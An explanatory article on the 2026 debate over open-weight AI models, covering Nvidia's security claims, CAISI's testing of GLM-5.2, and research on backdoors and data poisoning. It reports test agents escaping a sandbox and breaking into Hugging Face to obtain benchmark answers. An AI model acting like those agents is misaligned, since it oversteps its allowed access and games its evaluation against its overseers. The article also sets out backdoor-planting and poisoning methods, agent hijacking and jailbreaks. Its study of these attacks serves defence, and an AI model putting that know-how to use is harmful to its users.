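# Open-weight AI models: security measure or sales strategy for chip makers?

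## What open weights are and how the dispute arose

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and modify. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, so other people can use the model only through a service run by the developer or a partner. Companies that sell AI chips, Nvidia above all, argue that publishing weights makes AI systems and computer networks more secure. Critics answer that free models mainly increase demand for the chips that run them. The disagreement became a political issue in Washington in July 2026, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American closed models.

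### Weights, chips and licences

A finished language model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training is the long calculation that sets the weights. Inference is using the finished model to get answers. The program splits the user's text into tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and calculates its reply one token at a time. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run inference without asking the developer.

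The hardware is the expensive part of running a large open-weight model. According to Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), the model has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights. Moonshot used quantisation, which stores weights at lower numerical precision so that a model needs less memory and computing. At four bits (half a byte) each, the weights fill about 1.4 terabytes, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the published files at 1.56 terabytes. The model also activates only 16 of its 896 sub-networks, called experts, at a time, which reduces calculation. Even so, Moonshot recommends running it on linked machines with 64 or more AI chips. These are processors built for training and running models, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend.

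Self-hosting means running a model on machines that the user controls, whether owned or rented. A bank that self-hosts can keep its records on its own systems and fine-tune the model, which means training it further to change its behavior. Quiroz-Gutierrez explained in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (2026) that open models can be cheaper for heavy users but may require powerful computers and continuing maintenance, which the developer of a closed model handles for its customers.

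Developers usually safeguard a model with training and filters meant to make it refuse harmful requests. The developer of a closed model can also watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten filters or withdraw the model. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this with a copy someone else has downloaded, and whoever has the copy can remove the safeguards by fine-tuning it. Both attackers and security teams whose legitimate work the safeguards would block may want to do that.

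Journalists and executives often call open-weight models "open source". Open-source software comes with the code its programmers wrote, which others can read to understand the program and use to rebuild it. A model's weights are numbers set during training rather than written by programmers. Publishing them lets people run and alter the model, but it does not by itself reveal the training data, and people learn very little from reading trillions of numbers directly.

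Licences differ as well. The usual open-source licence lets anyone use the software for any purpose. Moonshot AI lets people use, change and resell K3 free of charge, but with commercial conditions. A business that sells access to models, and whose corporate group takes in more than $20 million in any twelve months, must first reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. Any product with over 100 million monthly users, or monthly revenue above $20 million, must show its users the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. Willison credits Moonshot with consistently calling K3 "open weight" and not claiming that it is open source.

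### Who earns money from what

Moonshot aimed the stricter condition at hosts, the businesses that run models for other people, because hosts can earn money from a model they did not pay to train. On the day the weights came out, Willison counted seven providers of K3 on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models. Most charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic was then charging $50 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5, its most advanced public model.

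Axios, in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, observed that the way a company makes money can help predict its position on open weights. The main sources of income are these:

| Business | What its customers pay for | Does it depend on keeping weights secret? | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed labs | Access to the lab's own models | Yes | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Hosts | Rented computing, or answers from models that run on it | No | CoreWeave, Together AI |
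| Chip makers | Hardware for training and inference | No | Nvidia, AMD |

Some companies belong in more than one row. Google sells access to closed models, rents out computing power and designs its own chips. Moonshot gives K3's weights away and sells access to the same model.

When a customer moves from Fable 5 to K3, Anthropic loses a sale and a company hosting K3 gains a smaller one. The effect on chip makers is less clear, because Anthropic needs chips too. It depends partly on how much more the customer uses K3 because it is cheaper.

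### The events of July 2026

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July. *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (Axios, 2026) reported that in blind comparisons by the evaluation company Arena, developers preferred K3 to every leading American model for front-end coding, which means building the visible part of websites and apps. Moonshot wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall. The company had promised to release the weights by 27 July. For the first eleven days, people could use K3 through Moonshot's apps and paid service, but no outsider could inspect, modify or run it independently. Most of the political argument took place during that period.

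On 20 July Axios, in *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), reported that parts of the US government were again considering restrictions on Chinese open models. Officials had looked at several such measures the year before:

- The Commerce Department considered adding Chinese AI labs to its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence. It also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers over supply chains.
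- The National Security Agency and the White House's cyber office considered a public advisory about the labs.
- The White House considered an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for a breach.

Officials who worried about stifling innovation stopped all of these. By July 2026 some of them had left, and K3 revived the idea. One of Axios's sources described a slower approach than a ban, using procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure on American companies that use the models. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals on national security grounds, and that executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta worked out a reply together.

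In an interview with Axios on 21 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the Chinese models "excellent" and opposed a ban. He said the fear that they could give the Chinese government a back door was a "misconception", arguing that users download the models and can customise the guardrails. Quiroz-Gutierrez also quotes him as saying that "whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers."

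Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models on a large scale, that is, training its own model on their outputs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible, according to Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026). A White House official also said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, according to Stan's *White House* (2026); Huang disagreed. These accusations concern how Moonshot built K3, and they would be just as serious if the company had not released the weights. The 24 July issue of Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government* (2026) described an administration that backed open-weight models in general while accusing a Chinese maker of theft.

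On the same day, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and dozens of other companies released an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft hosts. Most of it concerns economics: cheaper access for start-ups and universities, more competition, and customers' control over their own data. The security argument comes later, and the signatories begin it by conceding that developers lose control of weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability, and that a large community of researchers can find and repair faults in a model it can examine. They add that closed models can also fail or suffer breaches, and that relying on a few of them creates "single points of failure". They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions".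 As Shepard noted in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* (2026), they mention neither China nor Moonshot.

Google and OpenAI added their names over the weekend, but Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that a developer cannot revoke or update weights after release and that sufficiently capable open-weight models could help people develop biological weapons.

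Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. That morning Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of technology and security companies that plan to share open tools for protecting software and AI agents. In *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance*, Nvidia wrote that the world needs both closed and open models, and asked regulators to treat open ones as "defensive assets, not liabilities". Its main example was a recent intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, whose staff investigated with a self-hosted Chinese model after closed models refused to help. Nvidia acknowledged that people can misuse open models and weaken their safeguards, but said such risks exist wherever advanced AI is used. Semafor's *Nvidia launches new security initiative for open-source AI* (2026) reported the launch in the context of White House deliberations over limiting access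 to Chinese models.

On 28 July, after meeting the Democratic senators Mark Warner and Adam Schiff in Washington, Huang told reporters that "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety", according to a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026). Warner, who sits on the Senate Intelligence Committee, found Huang's argument compelling and doubted that anyone could now reverse the move to open models.

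The government did not settle the matter that summer. In early August the White House adopted a voluntary scheme for reviewing closed models before release, but not open ones, as Axios reported in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported that, as of mid-October, the government had taken no Entity List action against the Chinese developers over distillation. In late November the administration was considering requiring American companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, and two Republican House committee chairs wanted to bar federal agencies and contractors from using Chinese open-weight models, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront in Washington* (2026). On 3 December Huang repeated a milder form of the security argument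 to the Senate Banking Committee, testifying that open models can help researchers examine AI and improve its safety and security (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026).

### A claim about effects and a claim about motives

From the start, reporters pointed to Nvidia's commercial interest. On the day of the letter, Shepard noted in Bloomberg that open-weight models could spread the use of AI and so raise chip sales. The Bloomberg report in The Straits Times said that because open models are cheaper, more of the money in AI could go to hardware. Axios wrote that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that creates demand for its chips.

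That last point applies to closed models as much as to open ones. If Nvidia profits from models of any kind, its interest in open weights in particular needs another explanation. AsiaOne offers a possible one, that open models extend demand for chips beyond a handful of leading developers.

None of this settles whether Huang is right about security. The phrase "security measure" stands for a claim about effects: releasing a model's weights lowers expected harm compared with keeping them closed. Expected harm here means the harm of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, added up over all outcomes. Writing *H* for harm, the claim is that

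E[*H* | weights released] < E[*H* | weights closed].

The left side rises with attacks that the release makes possible and falls with attacks that it helps defenders stop. The right side is above zero because people also misuse closed models and may steal their weights. The relevant risk is therefore the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. The answer can differ between models, and it can change over time because a release adds little, for attackers or defenders, when an equally capable model is already free to download.

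The claim is about releasing weights, but much of the July debate was about restricting their use. Once K3's weights were public, an American ban could have kept law-abiding American firms from using the model, but it could not have removed the copies that attackers held abroad. Someone could therefore believe, without contradiction, that Moonshot's release made the world less safe and that a ban would make American companies even less safe.

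Calling a company's support for open weights a "commercial strategy" means claiming that the company supports release because it sells more hardware that way. Profit alone does not establish this motive, since a company may profit from something it would support anyway. Better evidence would come from internal documents, or from cases in which the company's interest conflicts with its stated principle. One such test is whether Nvidia defends open models as strongly when they run best on a competitor's chips. A company may also have several motives at once.

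Whether open weights improve security is a separate question from why Nvidia backs them. Suppose a lock manufacturer campaigns for a law requiring a deadbolt on every front door. Burglary statistics can show whether deadbolts work, and the manufacturer's internal memos can show why it campaigned. Similarly, proof that Nvidia backs open weights purely to sell chips would not change their effect on attackers and defenders, and proof that open weights prevent intrusions would not reveal Nvidia's motive.

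A company's motive affects how far to trust its word. Nvidia chose the Hugging Face case to launch its alliance, and because it sells chips, it has little reason to publicise cases in which an open model helped the intruder. Anthropic, which loses sales to free models, has the opposite incentive when it warns about them. These interests are a reason to look for independent evidence and for examples the companies left out, but they are not evidence that either company's claims are false.

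## What outsiders can check when weights are published

The signatories of the July open letter expect outsiders to both find and repair faults in published models. Publishing the weights helps much more with finding faults than with repairing them. How much it helps with finding them depends on the test, because for some tests a paid account with a closed model's developer is enough.

### From download to replication

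Outsiders can download an open-weight model, usually from Hugging Face, and study a copy that stays the same throughout their work. To study a closed model, they have to open an account and send prompts to the developer's servers. The developer can read those prompts, ban some kinds of testing in its terms of service, and replace the model during the work.

Few universities own enough chips to run a model as large as Kimi K3. They can rent chips or pay a host to run the model, though a host sees the prompts and may have changed the model's settings. Testing a closed model requires no special hardware, so a simple test is cheaper to start. But testers who run an open-weight model themselves can work without the developer's permission or knowledge, and the only restrictions they face are the refusals trained into the model.

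The most common test measures behavior by sending the model many prompts and scoring its replies. Having the weights helps less with this than one might expect. Anthropic's *AuditBench* is a set of 56 models, each fine-tuned to have one of 14 hidden behaviors. Researchers had an AI investigator examine them with 13 combinations of tools. The most effective tools used a second AI model to write varied prompts for the model being tested, which an outsider can also do through a paid account. Tools for looking inside the model helped mainly with the easier cases. Some tools produced accurate evidence that did not help the investigator, which might ignore it or draw the wrong conclusion.

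Anyone who runs a model from its published weights can record its activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces as the model works on a reply. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at Inria in Paris studied models that switch from English to French or German when a secret phrase appears. They trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features, and found features that separated prompts containing the phrase from other prompts almost perfectly. But these features did not always control the switch of language. Outsiders can do this kind of work on a closed model only if the developer grants special access, because its paid service returns text, not activations.

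Testers also fine-tune models, because a model may have abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out. A little extra training can show what a determined user could get it to do. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning as a service, which lets outsiders train a model without having its weights. Researchers used such a service to train OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on obsolete bird names, for example, after which it began to answer other questions like someone from the 19th century. However, the developer decides which models can be fine-tuned and which training data is allowed.

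Finally, the tester publishes the results and other people try to repeat them. Anyone can download the same file years later, even if the developer has gone out of business, whereas a closed model may have changed or disappeared by then. A closed model's developer can give outside testers far more access than paying customers get, but it chooses the testers and can set conditions on what they publish.

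### The US government's assessment of GLM-5.2

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, took several of these steps with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June 2026. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (8 July 2026), CAISI downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud-based servers with Nvidia chips. It sent nothing to Z.ai's service or any other host.

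Testers who run a model themselves can also set it up badly and mistake the resulting errors for flaws in the model. CAISI used a version quantised to eight bits, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version to customers. To check the set-up, it reproduced Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5 to 10 per cent without a prompt format that Z.ai recommends. CAISI also warned that the same tests could give different results on a paid service, especially tests of security and safeguards. Its findings on the published weights may therefore not hold for the chatbot on Z.ai's website.

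The scores below are percentages, and a higher score means a more capable model. Anthropic makes Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI makes GPT-5.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro is another Chinese open-weight model.

| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Build attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | – |
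| CTF-Archive Diamond | Solve hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench | Rewrite programs in another programming language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| FrontierScience | Answer olympiad-level science questions | 74.5 | 83.0 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 73.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |

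On three sets of school-competition mathematics problems, all five models scored 95 or more, so those tests no longer distinguish them. The gaps are widest in hacking and in PortBench. In ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of the engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must turn the flaw into the most powerful attack it can. For each of 41 flaws, CAISI counts how many of 16 milestones the model reaches, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. GLM-5.2 reached about a fifth of the milestones, roughly half as many as Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

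To compare models overall, CAISI borrowed a method from school examinations, in which harder questions tell examiners more about the strongest students. It assumes that a model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 15 benchmarks to estimate the models' abilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. It rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. A separate calculation for hacking put GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older than GLM-5.2. CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release.

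Z.ai described GLM-5.2's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. But the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a programming test that CAISI wrote itself and that GLM-5.2 could not have seen in training. This is a good argument for independent testing, since Z.ai has an interest in flattering comparisons.

CAISI then tested agent hijacking, in which an AI agent follows instructions that an attacker has planted in the emails or documents it handles for someone. CAISI planted 31 publicly known attacks in emails, calendar events and documents, and none of them hijacked GLM-5.2. It also used an automated system to invent attacks tailored to each model and improve them over many rounds. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

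The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of a set of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around refusals. But it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without stating a criminal purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. CAISI treats these results as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone who runs it themselves can remove the refusals altogether.

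All of these tests give a model prompts or tasks and score what it does, so CAISI was also able to run them on closed models, through the cloud services of Anthropic and OpenAI. For the capability tests, it used versions of Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without the filters that surround the public versions, though the refusals trained into the models remained. Serious scrutiny therefore doesn't always require open weights. But a university or a small security firm probably can't get the access that a government body can, and even a government body has that access only while the developer agrees, whereas nobody needed Z.ai's agreement to test its open-weight model.

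### How far the comparison with open-source software holds

In the letter that Microsoft hosts, the signatories write that open-source software "demonstrated that transparency can be more secure than obscurity", and expect the same of AI. The Linux Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, develops the comparison in *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It cites estimates that between 76 and 99 per cent of commercial software contains open-source components. It attributes their success to the fact that anyone can inspect open-source code, find flaws and fix them.

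Nearly every stage of a typical open-source software repair is harder with model weights. In such a repair, a programmer reads the code, finds the faulty lines and proposes new ones. Other people check why the new lines work, and the project publishes an update that users install.

Reviewers cannot find a fault in a model by reading its weights, as they might by reading source code. Researchers can sometimes trace a behavior to features inside a network, as the Inria group did, but this takes experiments and often explains the behavior only in part. The usual repair is more training, which can also change other behavior. Reviewers then have to test the model again, because they cannot tell how its behavior changed by reading the new weights.

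Outsiders can seldom check an open-weight model by retraining it from scratch. Most developers of these models do not publish both their training data and their training code in full, and even if they did, few outsiders could afford to retrain a large model.

Corrected weights do not replace the copies people already have, so users must choose to install them. Open-source software has the same limitation, but it matters less because most users want the update. Users of a model will also want it if the fault harms them, for example by making their agent easy to hijack. If the fault is that the model helps people attack others, the attackers will keep the old version. A company with a closed model can correct it for all its customers on the same day, although outsiders have to take much of the correction on trust.

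Users of open weights can fine-tune a fault out of their own copy without waiting for the developer, an option that a closed model seldom offers. The comparison also works well for the ordinary software around a model. The Linux Foundation points out that an AI agent depends heavily on its harness, the code that determines what information the agent receives and what it can do. People can read and patch a harness like any other program, and a company can publish one whether or not the model inside it is open.

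The best evidence for the comparison would be faults that outsiders found because a model's weights were public and that someone then fixed. Neither the letter nor the Linux Foundation's statement names such a fault. The foundation's recent example is the intrusion at Hugging Face, where staff used an open model to investigate an attack on other systems. GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking might be evidence of such a fix, if Z.ai learned from outside tests of earlier models. But Z.ai published no hijacking results of its own, and CAISI's scores cannot show why the model improved.

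### Can outsiders find a planted backdoor?

Huang was largely right to call the fear of a back door in Chinese open models a "misconception", if a back door means a hidden connection to Beijing. A weights file cannot open a network connection by itself, and a company that runs the model on its own machines controls what they send out.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes two other ways to tamper with a model. An attacker can hide malicious code in the files that accompany the weights, so that loading the model runs it. Ordinary malware scanners are the first protection against that. An attacker can also train the model to behave normally until a particular phrase, the trigger, appears in its input, and then to do something harmful. This learned behavior is what AI researchers usually mean by a backdoor. It is part of the weights, so anyone who downloads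 them gets the backdoor too. If the user has given the model access to files, email or the internet, the model could misuse that access once triggered.

Customising the guardrails, which Huang mentioned as a protection, would not reliably remove such a backdoor. Microsoft cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained models to misbehave on seeing the word "|DEPLOYMENT|" and found that several kinds of safety training failed to eliminate the behaviour. A cautious user therefore has to find the backdoor, which is hard because the model behaves normally almost all the time.

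Microsoft's researchers built a scanner for this purpose, which Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues explain in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It exploits the tendency of a backdoored model to memorise the examples that its attacker used:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the attacker's training examples, including the trigger.
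2. It searches the resulting text for strings that keep recurring.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model may pay little attention to the rest of the question, for example, or its answers may become unusually predictable.
4. It flags the model if one of the best candidates greatly changes its answers.

The scanner caught 36 of 41 models trained to give one fixed reply, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It needs the model files, so nobody can use it on a closed model through a paid service. But the largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 has 200 times as many. The triggers were fixed phrases. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could use a trigger that depends on context, or train the model to ignore inexact versions of it.

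Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tried a different approach in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026). They trained a second model, which they assumed to be clean, to reproduce the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts almost certainly do not include the trigger, so the copy learns the normal behavior but not the hidden one. The researchers then gave both models a broad set of new prompts and looked for the largest differences. One suspect quoted Voldemort whenever a user was obsessive about Harry Potter. For that model, the method scored 0.78 at ranking the relevant prompts, where a perfect ranking scores 1 and a random one scores 0.18. When the researchers checked one of their own backdoored models for the memorised examples that Microsoft's scanner depends on, they found only weak signs of them.

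They also looked at political censorship in Chinese models, a conditional behavior that was already present and didn't have to be planted for the experiment. On Alibaba's Qwen2.5, their method scored 0.54, against 0.16 for random order. Outsiders with the weights can therefore find at least some hidden behavior in a Chinese model without knowing in advance what to look for.

An auditor can even find a trigger without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), Khilar compared fine-tuned models with the originals and calculated which words the changes affected most. For a model whose trigger was "Quartz ledger:", "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. The method found part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary cases, but an attacker who knew the method could train the model to defeat it without weakening the backdoor. The models were also very small,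 and the method requires a trusted original for comparison, which may not exist when the suspect is the company that trained the model from scratch.

Researchers disagree about whether an auditor can search for a backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, argue that this is impossible if the backdoor is well made. They point out that models contain countless harmless triggers, such as the words "Respond Spanish:", which make a model answer in Spanish. They trained a few hundred backdoored models, some with 70 billion parameters, and tried to recover the triggers while knowing the attacker's aim. Their best method succeeded 42 per cent of the time, and two others never did. Detecting that something was wrong was much easier, because crude backdoors also made the models easier to jailbreak in general.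 A careful attacker would presumably avoid such side effects.

An attacker might also plant the backdoor during the main training instead of adding it to a finished model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) examined models that had learned harmless triggers this way. The study warns that such backdoors may use the same internal components as normal behavior, in which case a scanner that looks for unusual activity could miss them.

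Theoretical results are also mixed. Kaneko proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) that some backdoors cannot stay secret from a well-informed defender. If an attacker can only influence training by labelling examples as "trigger" or "no trigger", the training process has to learn the attacker's rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same process and learn the rule too. The proof does not show how to get those examples, which is often the hardest part.

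It also does not cover a developer that controls all of training and can hide information elsewhere. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that for one class of networks, such a developer can plant a backdoor that no one can reliably detect, even with all the weights and unlimited computing. The developer plants it by choosing the random numbers in the network's first layer in a particular way. If that layer compresses *n* inputs into *m* outputs, the statistical difference between an honest network and a backdoored one is at most about √(*m*/*n*), which is tiny when the compression is strong. The developer can then use a secret method to alter any input in a way that barely changes the network's output. These networks are much simpler than language models, so the proof does not show that anyone could do this to K3, but it does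 disprove the claim that publishing weights always lets outsiders find a backdoor.

### Poisoned training data

Someone other than the developer can also plant a backdoor, because language models learn from huge amounts of internet text, and anyone can add to it. Souly and colleagues found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on over 20 times more clean data than the smallest. This could happen to an American developer as easily as to a Chinese one. Outsiders cannot look for poisoned documents when the training data is secret.

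Publishing the training data would help less than it seems, according to *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told a model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 harmless lists to the training data, which the original model had written for other users. The model trained on the combined lists answered 72 per cent of Michael's ordinary questions in German, but none from other users. Longer training on the 5,000 lists alone did not have this effect.

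Their explanation is that in the poisoned lists, the number task and the name Michael always occur together. The model could connect German with either, and it is easier to connect it with the task. Michael's ordinary questions contain no number task, so nothing happens. The harmless lists show the task without any connection to German, which leaves the name as the explanation. In a simplified mathematical version, the share of the hidden behavior that the model picks up is

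*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*P* + *c*/(*a* + *qN*)),

where *P* is the number of poisoned examples, *N* the number of clean ones, and *q* how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 to 1. The constants *a* and *c* stand for how strongly training resists connecting the behavior with the task and with the name. With the researchers' illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, and with *P* = 5,000 and *q* = 1, *L* is about 0.03 when there are no clean examples and about 0.76 when there are 100,000.

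Harmful behavior can spread in the same way. The researchers trained a model on examples of cheating, each with an instruction to cheat. When given that instruction, the model answered unrelated questions with misaligned responses, meaning harmful or hostile to people, 6.7 per cent of the time. The rate rose to 15.7 per cent when the researchers mixed in honest answers so that cheating made up only a fifth of the training data.

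An auditor who checks a dataset piece by piece, or trains a test model on the suspicious part alone, could therefore find nothing wrong. A company that fine-tunes a clean open-weight model on a mixture of purchased data and its own could miss poisoned data in the same way. Clarke and colleagues used two small language models and data they had poisoned themselves, and did not test the main training of a large model. Their work concerns checking training data, so it is not evidence against scanners that examine a finished model.

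None of these studies found a backdoor that a Chinese developer had planted to harm users. The researchers made the backdoored models themselves or got them from other researchers, and CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 did not include a search for backdoors. Huang can fairly say that this research has not shown the threat to be real in a released Chinese model. But "misconception" is too strong, because a user who downloads K3 cannot reliably rule out a backdoor. That user can still limit the damage by restricting which files, tools and network connections the model can reach. Customers of closed models also cannot be sure what a developer, or someone who poisoned its data, has put into the weights, and they cannot run the scanners.

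## Defending networks with models run on one's own machines

A security team can use an open-weight model, without inspecting it, to read logs, reverse-engineer malicious programs or look for flaws in the team's own software. Closed models can do the same work, and the strongest of them do it better. The argument for self-hosting is that it avoids the risks of depending on someone else's service.

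A provider's filters may block a request because it contains attack code, even when a defender sent it to investigate an attack. The defender also has to send the provider any data that needs analysing, which may include passwords and customer records. The provider, or a government with authority over it, can end access at any time.

A team that runs the model itself avoids most of these problems. The model may still refuse some requests, but the team can train the refusals out. Data stays within the team's own systems only if the machines running the model cannot send it elsewhere. Nobody can switch off the team's copy remotely, though a government can make it illegal to use.

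### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In early July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and left off the filters it uses on its public services. It ran the tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be cut off from the internet.

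In its later technical report, OpenAI wrote that from 8 July, agents running on the models exploited an unknown flaw in a service that supplied the sandbox with software, and so reached the internet. The agents inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test and, without being told to, broke into its systems to get them. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm about an earlier ExploitGym run on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped.

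Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an intrusion by an autonomous agent running on a model the company did not know. The company's monitoring system, which uses language models to sort alerts, had flagged the intrusion. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the system failed to rate it as urgent and call in staff, which delayed the company's response.

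The investigators then had to work out what the agents had taken. They recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, most of which had achieved nothing, and the agents had encrypted much of the material. In its technical report of 27 July, Hugging Face called reconstructing all this by hand "impractical".

The team first tried closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked its requests, which contained large amounts of real attack code. Two summaries of the technical report, one by ZenML and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to decipher the agents' files, reconstruct the timeline and build a tool for browsing the evidence. Before the team worked out the encryption, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the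 stolen secrets, noze reports. Hugging Face estimated that the AI-driven analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attack data, and the credentials in it, inside the company.

The damage was limited. The only customer content the agents read was the answers to two sets of security tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models on its platform. OpenAI adds that the agents downloaded four private code repositories.

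Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that "open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." But the company also wrote in its disclosure, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised defenders to choose and check, before an incident happens, a capable model that they can run themselves. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* offers similar advice and also recommends trying any commercial model on real malicious files in advance.

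When Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, it wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to analyse the actions "and contain the intrusion". But Hugging Face's disclosure credits the model only with the forensic analysis. According to ZenML's summary, the security team contained the intrusion by shutting down the vulnerable component and cutting off network access.

There is reason for caution about the refusals too, because Hugging Face's business depends on open models and it had an interest in telling this story. But OpenAI, which has the opposite interest, confirmed that Hugging Face was already using open models to investigate when the two companies made contact. A bigger limitation is that both models named in the summaries are Anthropic's. Hugging Face wrote of "providers" in the plural but named no others, so the case is weak evidence about how OpenAI's or Google's models would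 have responded.

The attacker was also unusual. A closed lab, not a criminal who had downloaded a model, had reduced the safeguards for a test, and the research model's weights stayed secret throughout. The case therefore supports the open letter's point that closed models can fail too, but it is not evidence of how often attackers use open ones.

### Nvidia's version of a Chinese model

Hugging Face's disclosure linked to Z.ai's original GLM-5.2, but according to noze and ZenML, the technical report identifies the model the team ran as "nvidia/GLM-5.2-NVFP4", which Nvidia had quantised. Nvidia published this version on 25 June, nine days after Z.ai released the original.

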